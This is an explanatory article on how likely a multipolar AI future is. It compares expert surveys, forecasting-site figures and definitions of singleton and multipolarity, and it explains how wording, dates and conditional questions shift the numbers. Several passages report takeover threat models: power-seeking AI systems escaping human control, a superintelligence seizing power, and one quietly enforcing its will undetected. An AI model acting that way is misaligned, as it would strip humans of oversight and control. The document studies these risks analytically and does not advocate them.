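# How likely is a multipolar AI future? Expert estimates, why they differ, and how to combine them

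## What is a multipolar AI future, and what does a probability for it mean?

A multipolar AI future is a world in which several independent actors hold advanced artificial intelligence and compete, none of them dominates, and no shared rules bind them all. The actors may be states, companies or the AI systems themselves. People usually contrast this with a world in which one actor, or one institution above all the actors, has the final say. Published probabilities for a multipolar future range from about one in ten to well over half. They differ partly because people disagree about the world, and partly because they define "multipolar" differently and attach their percentages to different questions.

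### Singleton and decisive strategic advantage

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) uses "singleton", a term from set theory for a set with one member, to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

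A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine (one far beyond human ability) that nobody else could threaten. Bostrom also includes a world in which all advanced cultures have come to share the same basic values, and one in which everyone follows a single self-enforcing moral code detailed enough to produce coordinated action. A singleton can contain many agents pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does. All these singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems, such as halting an arms race that every participant would like to end but none will quit on its own.

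The textbook page *What is an AI singleton?* defines an "AI singleton" more narrowly than Bostrom defines a singleton, as an AI with decisive and lasting power over all other AIs and all humans. A world government that kept firm control of its AI would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition but not an AI singleton. So if someone gives an AI singleton a 10% probability, the remaining 90% covers such a government as well as multipolar worlds.

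A singleton could arise through a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines this as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) is more exact, requiring the holder to have effective countermeasures against every possible move by its opponents. The holder need not be an AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) applies the term to a state racing towards superintelligence, and leaves open whether cyberattacks would be enough, or whether persuasion and propaganda could suffice without any attack. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives the example of using the advantage to forcibly stop all other AI programmes, by threat or military engagement.

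A decisive strategic advantage is an ability, though, and its holder may leave it unused. The early American monopoly on nuclear weapons is a good test case, and readers argued about it under Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. One reader thought that the United States could have dominated the world by striking Soviet cities with its first few bombs and rapidly building more. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing a large part of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941–42, and would probably have responded to the loss of a few more cities by overrunning the rest of Europe. Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation, takes the second view: the American lead was too small for dominance. But suppose the first reader was right. Then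 the United States had a decisive strategic advantage, declined to use it, and the world stayed multipolar anyway. The probability that somebody gains such an advantage is therefore not the probability of a singleton. (The gap runs the other way too, since states could agree to create a singleton without any of them being far ahead.)

Neither outcome is good by definition. Bostrom argues that a singleton could prevent arms races and other destructive competition that independent powers may be unable to stop. The case against a singleton is that a bad one would ruin the whole civilization. It would have none of the neighbours that can overtake a state that ruins itself today, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for reform.

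### Three questions inside one word

*Superintelligence 17*, a later instalment of the same reading group, defines a multipolar scenario as one in which no single agent takes over the world. This broad definition leaves open at least three separate questions: how many actors can build frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day), whether common rules bind them, and whether humans or AI systems hold the power.

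Some writers count AI systems as the actors, rather than the people or institutions behind them. *The polarity problem* contrasts one superintelligence that defeats all others with a large population of them, and *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes the plural case as many AIs of roughly equal power, either in some sort of equilibrium or at least for a long period. The same future can be multipolar if we count AI systems and unipolar if we count the people or institutions in charge of them. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) points out that a single developer could deliberately create many AIs and balance them against one another.

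Common rules are harder to classify, because writers disagree about whether a world governed by a treaty is multipolar. Bostrom's 2017 paper describes a singleton as a regime that has solved the major problems of global coordination and bargaining. By that standard, ten AI powers under a treaty that none of them can evade are a singleton. *Scenarios and branch points* classifies much the same world as multipolar. In its multipolar scenario, outside factors such as international treaties stall AI systems before any of them reaches a decisive strategic advantage. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes a spectrum, with a diverse network of AI agents, humans and hybrids that cooperates through shared protocols, institutions and norms at the far multipolar end. Two people who expect the same treaty could therefore report very different probabilities of a multipolar future.

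Definitions of a multipolar future also differ on who holds power. Wu's "multi-AI competition" is a world where super-AIs are already in charge, each with partial power and none able to destroy or control the rest. Many other people picture governments and companies competing with AI as their tool. The difference matters because, as Joseph Carlsmith (2021) argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, many AI systems of comparable ability, competing and sometimes cooperating, could leave humans permanently without power, although discussions of AI catastrophe often assume a single rogue system that comes to dominate the world. Carlsmith compares humans among many such systems to chimpanzees, which are powerless today even though no one human or human institution rules the world. If nearly all of the most capable systems sought power in ways nobody intended and also drove most scientific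 and economic growth, Carlsmith would call the human position "tenuous" however many systems there were.

Some argue, more hopefully, that rival AIs would restrain any one that went wrong. *The polarity problem* examines this argument with a thought experiment. Suppose that each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all others, and its values don't affect whether it wins, the chance that the winner is good is 10%. Among twenty AIs, the chance that at least one is good is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The 88% figure assumes that the twenty are independent draws, but Bostrom notes that AIs copied from one template, or slightly modified from it, might all contain the same flaw. Having one good AI among twenty would also fall far short of putting humans in control. A high probability of a multipolar future is not, by itself, good or bad news about human survival.

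Four concrete cases show how the questions come apart.

| Case | Who can build frontier AI | Binding common rules | Who could hold power | Multipolar? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant lab | One company | Only those it imposes | Its owners, a government that controls it, or its AI | No, if it can dominate everyone else and does |
| US–China duopoly | Two states and their companies | None | Two governments, or their AI systems | Yes, in its smallest form |
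| Dozens of developers | Many companies and states | None | Humans, AI systems or a mixture | Yes |
| Many developers under a treaty | Many companies and states | Yes, and the parties keep them | Humans, AI systems or a mixture | No |

The dominant lab is the easiest case to misjudge, because a company can be well ahead of every competitor and still answer to courts, tax authorities and an army. The world remains multipolar unless the company's lead also gives it power over those institutions. It is unclear whether the duopoly counts as multipolar, because two may not be "several". *Multipolar AI is Underrated* places a handful of national AI projects in the middle of its spectrum, so a forecaster who accepts that spectrum might reasonably not call two rival governments multipolar.

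How to classify a treaty depends on whether the parties comply. If none of them do, the world still belongs in the row above. If they do comply, the world is no longer multipolar as defined at the start, but whether it is also a singleton depends on how much the treaty covers. An agreement that limited only the size of training runs would leave its members free to fight over territory and trade, so it would fall well short of Bostrom's single agency at the top.

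The column on power deliberately has almost the same entry in every row, because knowing how many developers there are and what they have agreed doesn't tell us whether they still control the AI systems they have built.

### The starting position in December 2026

Several American companies are at or near the frontier, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest models the public can use. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, come from Chinese developers and are some months behind. No treaty binds both American and Chinese developers to a limit on how capable their systems may be, and humans still hold political and economic power. So if "advanced AI" means today's AI, the world is already multipolar. Forecasts are about whether it will stay multipolar once AI systems are much more capable.

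### Probability for an event that happens once

A probability for a multipolar future is a subjective probability, a person's degree of belief that it will happen, stated as a number from 0 to 100%. It cannot be a frequency, like the share of heads in a thousand coin tosses, because nobody can run the next twenty-five years a thousand times and count how many runs end in a singleton. One way to make the number concrete is to compare bets. If Anna puts a multipolar world at 60%, she should be indifferent between a prize that pays out if that world comes about and the same prize for drawing a red ball at random from an urn with 60 red balls in 100.

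Estimates like this can change a lot without anyone having made a mistake. In April 2021, Carlsmith put the chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5% and called the estimate "highly-unstable". By May 2022, he had raised it to more than 10%. He also advised caution because the probabilities were subjective, the claims they were assigned to were imprecisely worded, and those claims were steps in a longer argument. All three reasons also apply to most estimates of a multipolar future.

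Subjective probabilities can still be criticized, and the main test is calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 60% of the events to which they assign a 60% chance actually happen, and likewise for other probabilities. It takes a hundred or so resolved forecasts to distinguish a forecaster whose "60%" events happen 60% of the time from one whose "60%" events happen half the time. A single forecast can still be scored. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Anna's 60% would score 0.16 if the multipolar world arrives and 0.36 if it doesn't, but one score is very weak evidence of whether 60% was sensible.

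For a forecast about 2050, even that one score is more than twenty years away. A good record of forecasting elections or next year's AI benchmarks is some evidence of skill, but those questions resolve within months and have plenty of precedent, so it's unclear how much of the skill carries over. There may also be no agreed result to score the forecast against. Bostrom remarks that a superintelligent singleton might choose to act almost undetectably, enforcing a few background conditions while daily life went on. Observers in 2050 could see many competitors in such a world and record it as multipolar.

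Dates also matter. Bostrom's "singleton hypothesis" is that Earth-originating intelligent life will *eventually* form a singleton, so someone can accept it and still expect the world to be multipolar in 2050.

Finally, a probability can be conditional, which means it assumes that something else happens. Many forecasts about AI assume the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Suppose Anna thinks there is an 80% chance that it arrives by 2050, and a 60% chance that the world of 2050 is multipolar *if* it has arrived. Her probability that both happen is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. If transformative AI hasn't arrived, she expects the world to look much as it does now, with several competing developers, so she gives a multipolar 2050 a 90% chance in that case. That adds 0.2 × 0.9, or 18 percentage points, so her unconditional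 probability of a multipolar 2050 is 66%.

Anna could truthfully report 60%, 48% or 66%, depending on the question. Ben agrees with both of her conditional judgements but gives transformative AI only a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. His probability of both transformative AI by 2050 and a multipolar future is 30%, against her 48%, and his unconditional probability of a multipolar future is 75%, against her 66%. Ben looks more sceptical than Anna about a multipolar future by the first figure and more confident by the second, though they disagree only about when transformative AI will arrive.

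## What estimates exist, and who gave them?

Very few people have directly estimated the probability of a multipolar AI future. Most published figures are for related questions, such as how many developers will be at the frontier in 2035 or whether a singleton will form. The largest group of experts marked positions on a slider, and the groups that gave probabilities were small or answered a narrower question.

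Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report the largest and most recent survey, which the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, ran in 2026. Metaculus, a forecasting site whose members post probabilities and build track records, has two relevant questions, *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023) and *Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate the world economy* (2024). Manifold, where people bet play money, has a small market titled *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period*.

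Two older sources record the views of AI researchers: a set of interviews, Emerj's *Will Artificial Intelligence Form a Singleton*, and a 2021 survey by Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives odds on an American–Chinese pause. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, publishes its own probability ranges.

| Source | When | People | Question | Horizon | Figure | Kind of figure |
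|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt and Segal, capability | April–June 2026 | 362 responses | "By 2035, how concentrated or diffused do you expect frontier AI capabilities to be?" | 2035 | 54% diffuse, 46% concentrated | Share of respondents |
| Brandt and Segal, governance | April–June 2026 | 362 responses | "By 2035, how coherent or fragmented do you expect international AI governance to be?" | 2035 | Over 80% expect low coherence; mean 32, median 29 | Share of respondents; slider positions |
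| Metaculus, singleton | Early 2025 | 54 | "Will transformative AI result in a singleton (as opposed to a multipolar world)?" | 2050 | 50% (17–74%) | Pooled probability |
| Metaculus, singleton | November 2025 | 59 | The same | 2050 | 33% | Pooled probability |
| Metaculus, company | December 2024 | 54 | "Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate the world economy?" | 2036 | 7% (2–16%) | Pooled probability |
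| Metaculus, company | July 2025 | 58 | The same | 2036 | 3% (1–14%) | Pooled probability |
| *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period* | Open since 2023 or earlier | Small market | Will one superintelligence outgrow every single government before a second one exists? | 2300 | 64% | Play-money market price |
| Emerj | Around 2020 | 32 interviewed | Will AI unite or fragment as it develops? | None | 58% fragment, 21% unite, 21% neither or both | Share of answers |
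| Carlier, Clarke and Schuett | 2021 | AI safety and governance researchers | If AI causes an existential catastrophe, which scenario was it? | None | 16% one superintelligence; 34% two scenarios with many AI systems | Mean conditional probability |
| Astral Codex Ten | 2026 | 1 | Will the US and China agree on a well-designed pause before AI passes the point of no return? | No fixed date | 40% | Probability |
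| Longterm Wiki | Undated | Nobody named | How likely is a multipolar outcome? | None | 20–30% baseline; 10–50% across its variants | The site's own ranges |

Ignoring the last column of the table leads to bad comparisons. A share of respondents is a count of people, not a probability. If a hundred people each thought diffusion was 55% likely and had to pick a side, all of them would pick diffusion, and the reported share would be 100%. A slider position isn't a probability either, because someone who puts governance at 30 on a scale of coherence may be quite sure that the world will have a weak patchwork of rules.

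### The Council on Foreign Relations survey

CFR collected answers between April 30 and June 16, 2026. It emailed its own individual and corporate members, and members of the Council of Councils, its global network of foreign policy institutes. Of the 362 responses, 237 covered every section and 119 covered only the first two, which contain the questions that matter most here. In the questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, CFR told respondents that the frontier moves over time and that they should consider where it would be in 2035. So a respondent who expected dozens of developers to match the best models of 2026 by then, but two or three to stay well ahead, should have answered "concentrated".

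For capabilities, the slider ran from two or three actors able to build frontier systems to dozens able to do so independently. Respondents were split, with 54% leaning towards diffusion and 46% towards concentration. Only 10% gave a score between 40 and 60, and the rest clustered towards the two ends. An average of all the answers would therefore describe a world that few respondents expect.

Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, suggest that the two camps have incompatible views of how the technology will develop. One expects performance to keep depending on larger models, more data and more computing power, which would keep frontier development expensive and therefore rare. The other expects new algorithms, chips or other breakthroughs to make frontier models cheap enough for many developers. That's a plausible guess, but Brandt and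 Segal also mention that respondents may have meant different things by "diffusion".

Respondents' answers may have differed partly because they read "actor" differently. If we count countries, today's frontier has about two actors, which puts it at the concentrated end of the scale. If we count companies, it has more than three but far fewer than dozens. Two respondents who both expected 2035 to look like 2026 could therefore have set their sliders noticeably differently.

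The majority for diffusion is also narrow. The 362 responses are not a random sample of foreign policy experts, but even if they were, the margin of error on 54% would be about five percentage points either way, so an even split would fall within it.

Respondents agreed much more about governance. The scale ran from common rules that all major countries follow, with enforcement, to a separate and competing framework in each major country. More than 80% of respondents placed the world of 2035 on the less coherent half, and 52% gave coherence a score below 30. The mean was 32 and the median 29. (In the questionnaire, 0 stood for full coherence and 100 for full fragmentation. Brandt and Segal turned the scale round for publication, so a mean coherence of 32 corresponds to 68 on the slider that respondents moved.)

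#### How many expect both?

CFR combined the two sliders into four possible worlds and called the one with diffuse capability and fragmented governance "Fragmented Multipolarity". Brandt and Segal plot the answers on a two-by-two chart but don't say how many respondents fall in each quadrant. The published totals do limit what share of respondents could expect Fragmented Multipolarity.

If exactly 80% of respondents expect fragmentation, the other 20% expect coherence. Of the 54% who expect diffusion, at most 20% of all respondents can also expect coherence, so at least 54% − 20% = 34% must expect both diffusion and fragmentation. The share is at most 54%, which happens if everyone who expects diffusion also expects fragmentation. The same arithmetic gives limits for the other three worlds. The last column shows what the shares would be if answers to the two questions were unrelated.

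| CFR's name | Capability | Governance | Possible share | Share if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragmented Multipolarity | Diffuse | Fragmented | 34–54% | 43% |
| Contested Hegemony | Concentrated | Fragmented | 26–46% | 37% |
| Inclusive Governance | Diffuse | Coherent | 0–20% | 11% |
| Regulated Bipolarity | Concentrated | Coherent | 0–20% | 9% |

The true figure for fragmentation is somewhat above 80%, which would push the 34% up a little.

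About 80% of respondents expect a multipolar world in the minimal sense, counting the first two rows together rather than the top row alone. This sense includes two or three rivals with no binding rules between them, like the US–China duopoly. "Contested Hegemony" therefore counts, because the concentrated end of CFR's slider means two or three actors, even though the name suggests one power on top. Someone who thinks "several" must mean at least five would count only the top row, or even less.

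A complication in the other direction is that the slider has no position for a single dominant developer. For a respondent who expected one American company to leave everybody else behind, the closest available answer was the concentrated end. Some of the 46% may therefore be forecasting something close to a singleton, but we can't determine how many from the two sliders.

Later in the survey, CFR asked respondents to choose the most likely frontier landscape in 2035: a US–China duopoly far ahead of everyone else, a duopoly with several near-peers, American dominance, Chinese dominance, "genuine multipolarity" with at least five actors at or near the frontier, or something else. This is the survey's best question about polarity because it has separate options for one, two and many leaders. Brandt and Segal don't report the answers in either of their write-ups.

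#### Age, and what would change people's minds

Younger respondents were more likely to expect concentration. Among the 65 aged 35 to 49, 61% expected it, compared with 53% of the 64 aged 50 to 64 and 32% of the 95 aged 65 or over. The 29-point gap between the youngest and oldest of these groups is too large to attribute to chance.

The age gap also means that the headline result depends on who replied. Respondents aged 65 and over made up 41% of those who stated their age. Without them, the majority reverses, and about 57% of the remaining 129 expect concentration. Brandt and Segal don't break the answers down by technical knowledge, so their results don't show that we should trust the younger group more for knowing the technology better. The age gap could equally reflect something else, such as older respondents having watched computers and the internet spread.

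CFR also asked what effect various events would have if they happened within three years. A major open-source release at the frontier and a coalition of Global South states training frontier models on shared computing infrastructure would each spread capabilities more widely, according to more than 65% of respondents. More than 60% thought that the nationalization of a leading lab would concentrate capabilities, and more than 60% thought the same of a serious AI accident. For a conflict between the United States and China, 53% expected capabilities to become more concentrated and 53% expected governance to fragment. Mass protests against AI would have a minimal effect on who can build frontier systems according to 54%, while 22% expected concentration and 25% diffusion. On governance, 44% thought protests would bring more coherence and 35% thought they would do very little.

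More than 70% said that a binding treaty would make governance more coherent, and more than 70% said the same of a serious accident. It's a little odd that the figure for a treaty isn't close to 100%, but perhaps the other respondents pictured a treaty that nobody kept. More surprisingly, 43% expected a treaty to concentrate capabilities. Brandt and Segal suggest that these respondents were thinking of Cold War arms control, which was partly meant to limit the number of nuclear powers.

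Going by the most common answer on each axis, an accident, a treaty or a US–China conflict would each push the world towards a few developers, with common rules after an accident or a treaty but not after a conflict. The treaty answers also suggest that many respondents associate coherent governance with concentration. If the same association holds in their forecasts, the share expecting both diffusion and fragmentation is higher than the 43% in the table.

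#### Who the respondents were

The respondents are mostly American foreign policy specialists. Of those who filled in the optional profile, 84% were based in North America, 5% in Europe and 3% in East Asia and the Pacific, so the survey includes very little of what Chinese experts think, even though China is one of the two main competitors in the AI race. Only 17% gave AI or computer science research as their main field, and 10% worked in AI labs or infrastructure. On a five-point scale, 39% rated their knowledge of technical AI developments at 4 or 5, compared with 73% for international relations.

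Brandt and Segal say that the sample isn't statistically representative. The governance result still seems fairly reliable, since foreign policy experts are the right people to ask and a majority of over 80% would remain a majority after a good deal of reweighting. The capability result is much weaker, because the answer depends heavily on how the technology develops and the majority disappears when one age group is dropped.

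### Forecasting sites

The Metaculus question on a singleton comes closest to a direct probability. It opened in November 2023, takes forecasts until 2035 and resolves in 2050. In early 2025, the community forecast was 50%, with 54 forecasters and a displayed range of 17–74%. By November 2025, it had dropped to 33%, with 59 forecasters. If "multipolar world" covers everything that isn't a singleton, as the question's title suggests, the implied probability of a multipolar world rose from 50% to 67% in less than a year.

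Five new forecasters in a group of 59 would rarely move the median by 17 points on their own, so probably either some of the earlier forecasters had revised their views or the site's extra weight on recent forecasts had caused much of the rise. Either way, a handful of people can move this number. Other questions about advanced AI attract far more forecasters. By late 2025, 451 people had forecast on a Metaculus question from 2020 about whether the arrival of AI far more intelligent than humans will go well.

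The range is more informative than the midpoint. Metaculus ranges cover roughly the middle half of forecasts, so in early 2025 about a quarter of forecasters put the probability of a singleton below 17% and another quarter put it above 74%. As with CFR's capability question, the midpoint falls between two groups with opposite expectations and doesn't reflect a shared belief that the odds were even.

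The title also assumes that transformative AI arrives, so the 33% is a conditional probability.

Metaculus forecasters think it very unlikely that one company will dominate the world economy five years after the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people at all kinds of tasks). They put the probability at 7% in December 2024 and 3% in July 2025, by which time 58 people had made forecasts. This doesn't contradict a singleton forecast ten times as high, because a government or an AI system could become a singleton without any company dominating the economy, and a singleton could take longer than five years to form. The question also resolves at the start of 2036, so it covers the full five years only if AGI arrives by the start of 2031. Still, unless the two groups of forecasters have very different views, most of the probability in the singleton forecast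 must come from some route other than a company quickly buying up or outcompeting everyone else.

The Manifold market, which has the word "singleton" in its title, is priced at 64%. Its terms explain most of its apparent sharp disagreement with Metaculus. The market comes from a list of big questions by the sociologist Jacy Reese Anthis, who explains in the comments that it resolves to "yes" if three events happen in this order: a first superintelligence is created, it becomes more powerful than any single government, and a second superintelligence is created.

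That condition is much easier to meet than Bostrom's. An AI could be stronger than the American government and still lose to an alliance of governments, and the terms also allow other superintelligences to emerge later as real competitors. So a trader could buy "yes" and still expect a multipolar world without contradiction. The price is also weak evidence because few people have traded, the stakes are play money, the market closes in 2300, and the outcome depends on the market creator's judgement.

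### Two older surveys of researchers

Emerj, a market research firm, interviewed 32 AI researchers with PhDs about what would follow if machines surpassed human intelligence. The article is undated, but its examples, such as the row over 5G networks, place it around 2020. In a "united" future, one intelligence eventually directs all the other AIs or creates them as parts of itself. In a "fragmented" future, separate AIs form an ecosystem. Both scenarios concern the AI systems themselves, not the states or companies that own them. About 58% of answers fell on the fragmented side, 21% fell on the united side, and 21% were neither or both.

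The sample was probably 24 people rather than 32. No whole number of people out of 32 rounds to 58% or 21%, but 14, 5 and 5 out of 24 round to the published 58%, 21% and 21%. A sample of 24 also fits the shares that Emerj reports for individual reasons. If so, the majority for fragmentation is 14 people.

Their reasons matter more than their number. The most common reason, at 17% of all answers, was that competition keeps AIs separate, because rival companies want the same markets and rival states don't trust each other. James Hughes thought it unlikely that an AI belonging to the Chinese government would merge with one belonging to Google. The economist Robin Hanson argued that coordination is very hard and that civilization is learning it too slowly for AIs to coordinate easily on a global scale. By contrast, Roman Yampolskiy expected AIs to converge on the best algorithms and shared data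 until they formed a single superintelligence.

Some of the 14 predicted fragmentation because they doubted that general AI was coming at all. Andras Kornai thought that humans would probably remain unsurpassed as general intelligences while specialized algorithms overtook them in many fields. Roger Schank argued that AI had always been about building specialized systems, since knowing about horse racing doesn't help much in running a business. That argument looks much weaker now that one general-purpose model can do thousands of different jobs. A world of narrow tools also isn't the kind of multipolar AI future that concerns forecasters today, so the 58% shouldn't be read as the share of researchers who expected powerful AIs to compete.

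Emerj also compared these answers with the interviewees' views on how advanced AI would arrive. Nobody who expected a gradual "intelligence creep" predicted unity, and those who did predict unity tended to expect the singularity sooner. This would fit with fast progress favouring a single winner, but the evidence is anecdotal because only about five people predicted unity.

Carlier, Clarke and Schuett's survey, from 2021, concerned catastrophes only. They asked researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe (one that kills everybody or permanently ruins humanity's prospects) and to divide 100% among several explanations. On average, respondents gave 16% to a scenario in which a single superintelligence takes over. They gave 18% and 16% to two scenarios from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, both with many AI systems. In one, society gradually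 hands control to systems that chase measurable targets instead of what people really want; in the other, systems that seek influence for themselves eventually slip out of human control. War and misuse got 26%, and other causes 25%. (The figures add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.)

So these researchers thought catastrophes with many AI systems were about twice as likely as the classic story of one system seizing power. The 34 and 16 cover only futures with an AI catastrophe, so they don't give two-to-one odds on a multipolar future. If Clara thinks there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, her answers would divide up only that 10%, and we would learn nothing about whether the other 90% of her futures are multipolar. A catastrophe with many AI systems could also end in a singleton, if the systems settled their differences after pushing humans aside.

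### Numbers from individuals and expert panels

Well-known writers on this subject have argued for a particular outcome far more often than they have given a probability for it. Hanson and Hughes both gave Emerj reasons to expect a multipolar world, but no percentages. Bostrom's singleton hypothesis has no date, so it doesn't provide a figure for 2050 either.

Scott Alexander has published dozens of AI probabilities, but none for a singleton or a multipolar world. The nearest is a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed AI pause before the "point of no return", after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives negotiations a 15% chance of success if the American government decided to seek a pause today. The 40% estimate can't be converted into a probability of a multipolar future, because one side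 could win outright if there is no such pause, and competition could resume after the 20 to 50 years that Alexander thinks a good pause might buy.

Alexander's written scenario is more informative here than his numbers. In the future he describes as most likely on Astral Codex Ten, superintelligence appears in the labs around the late 2030s and then spreads out of them very quickly, which sounds multipolar, at least at first. But if the first AIs past the point of no return don't eliminate humanity, he gives a 30% chance that AI permanently curtails human potential in some other way. This figure combines partly misaligned AIs, AIs that serve an abhorrent regime, and disasters along the way such as nuclear war, so we can't extract the probability of a lasting dictatorship from it.

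The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) would be a good place to ask the question properly, since it regularly collects probabilities from AI experts, the general public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the main results of LEAP's May and June 2026 wave, and none of these headline forecasts is about dominance by one actor. The closest concerns power within countries. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040. That could happen while the world stays as multipolar as it is now, because countries that became authoritarian could still compete with other powers.

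Other forecasters have addressed narrower questions. Sentinel, a forecasting team, estimates a 73% chance (range 65–80%) that a Chinese model will reach the level of Anthropic's Fable by March 2027. It defines that level as a fixed score on a capability index. The leading American models may well have improved by then, so CFR's respondents, who had to consider a moving target, might not say that such a Chinese model had reached the frontier.

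### The Longterm Wiki's ranges

The lowest estimates come from the Longterm Wiki. It gives a multipolar outcome a baseline probability of 20–30%, with 30–50% for people who are pessimistic about coordination and 10–20% for optimists. It also lists a "median" of 25–30%.

The site names no survey or individual forecasters behind these figures, although a median and a breakdown into optimists and pessimists would normally summarize expert opinion. Without a set of answers, the median can't be checked. The ranges do illustrate how far a reasonable person's estimate might move, from 10% to 50%, depending on their view of coordination. But they should get no weight as evidence of what experts believe, and the "one in ten" that sometimes appears as the bottom of the expert range has no better source than this.

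## How far do wording, date and the list of alternatives move the number?

Two forecasters who agree about everything that will happen can still give probabilities of a multipolar future that differ by fifty percentage points if they answer slightly different questions. Some of the gap between the published figures must come from differences in wording, date and the list of alternatives. We should estimate the size of each effect before treating the rest of the gap as disagreement about AI.

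### What counts as multipolar

In the CFR survey discussed above, the same answers give different numbers depending on how we define "multipolar". About 80% of respondents expect a multipolar world without common rules if two or three rivals are enough to count, but only 34–54% do if the term requires wide diffusion.

Wording also affects AI researchers' forecasts. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, they gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every *occupation*, the date was 2116, 69 years later. The second date shouldn't be later, because occupations are made up of tasks, and a machine that can do every task can do every occupation.

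### Dates and conditions

Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster thinks a multipolar world has a 2% chance of ending in any given year, whether through conquest or agreement. The chance that today's multipolar world lasts until the end of 2035, nine years from now, is then 0.98⁹, or 83%. The chance that it lasts until the end of 2050 is 0.98²⁴, or 62%, and the chance that it lasts a century is 13%. The chance that it lasts forever is zero. CFR asked about 2035, Metaculus's singleton question resolves in 2050, and Bostrom's singleton hypothesis has no date, so this forecaster could sound optimistic about multipolarity when asked about 2035 and still agree with Bostrom.

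Many questions also assume that transformative AI arrives. Anna, in the earlier example, could truthfully report 60%, 48% or 66% depending on how the question treated that assumption. If a conditional question has a fixed end date, the answers still depend on when people expect transformative AI to arrive. Suppose two people agree about what AI competition is like, including that the 2% annual risk begins only once transformative AI exists. One expects it in 2030, which leaves twenty years for somebody to win or for everybody to agree, so her conditional probability of a multipolar 2050 is 67%. The other expects it in 2048 and reports 96%. The 29-point difference comes entirely from their expected arrival dates.

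A question about the world "ten years after transformative AI arrives" would avoid this problem, but it would have no fixed scoring date.

### Shares of people and probabilities

Brandt and Segal report that 54% of respondents expect frontier capabilities to diffuse. If each respondent chose the outcome they thought more likely, their average probability of diffusion could be anywhere from about 27% to 77%, so the 54% share is not itself a probability estimate. The average would be 27% (0.54 × 50%) if those who expect diffusion were barely over 50% and everyone else was certain of concentration. It would be 77% if those who expect diffusion were certain and everyone else was just under 50%. The same calculation for the 80% who expect fragmented governance gives an average probability of between 40% and 90%.

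In an election, for example, a candidate's share of the vote is different from their chance of winning. The statistical model in *Forecasting the 2020 Presidential Election* (2020) predicted that Donald Trump would get 45% of the two-party vote and gave him a 4% chance of winning. Reporting the 45% as his chance of winning would have overstated the model's estimate by a factor of about eleven.

#### The error in the LEAP survey

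In its first report on LEAP, its panel of AI experts, the Forecasting Research Institute mistakenly reported a predicted vote share as a probability in 2025. The survey described "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" AI progress up to the end of 2030 and asked panellists what percentage of the panel would, at that point, say each scenario best matched what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for "rapid", and the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

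Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the problem, and the pseudonymous blogger titotal analyzed it in December 2025 in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The institute had confused three quantities: the probability that progress will be rapid, the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, and the share of the panel that will choose it. It had asked for the share, but the report's main text described the answers as the probability of rapid progress, and a footnote described them as the probability that "rapid" would be the most common choice.

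The three quantities can differ widely even for somebody who reasons perfectly. In titotal's example, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks the panel will pick "rapid" 90% of the time if progress is rapid and 20% of the time if it isn't. Her probability that the panel picks "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%. Her best answer about the *share* depends on the scoring rule. LEAP scores this question by squared error, which rewards the average of the possible shares, and titotal puts the best answer at about 35%. Under absolute error, which rewards the median, her best answer would be about 20%.

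Suppose that 90% of panellists would choose "rapid" in a rapid world and 20% would choose it otherwise. An expert who understood the question and answered 23% must then put the probability of rapid progress at only about 4%, because 0.04 × 90% + 0.96 × 20% is roughly 23%. An expert who misread the question and gave her own probability would mean 23%. The published average mixes the two kinds of answer in unknown proportions. At least one panellist, the forecaster David Mathers, later said he had misread the question. titotal suspects that many others did too, since it takes up three and a half pages and doesn't end with a reminder of what it asked.

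The institute corrected the text, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". It also defended the design, arguing that a direct question about progress would be hard to score because people may well disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, while anyone can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger, from the LEAP team, added that asking about the panel helps separate the views of one stubborn expert from those of the group. He also said that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings.

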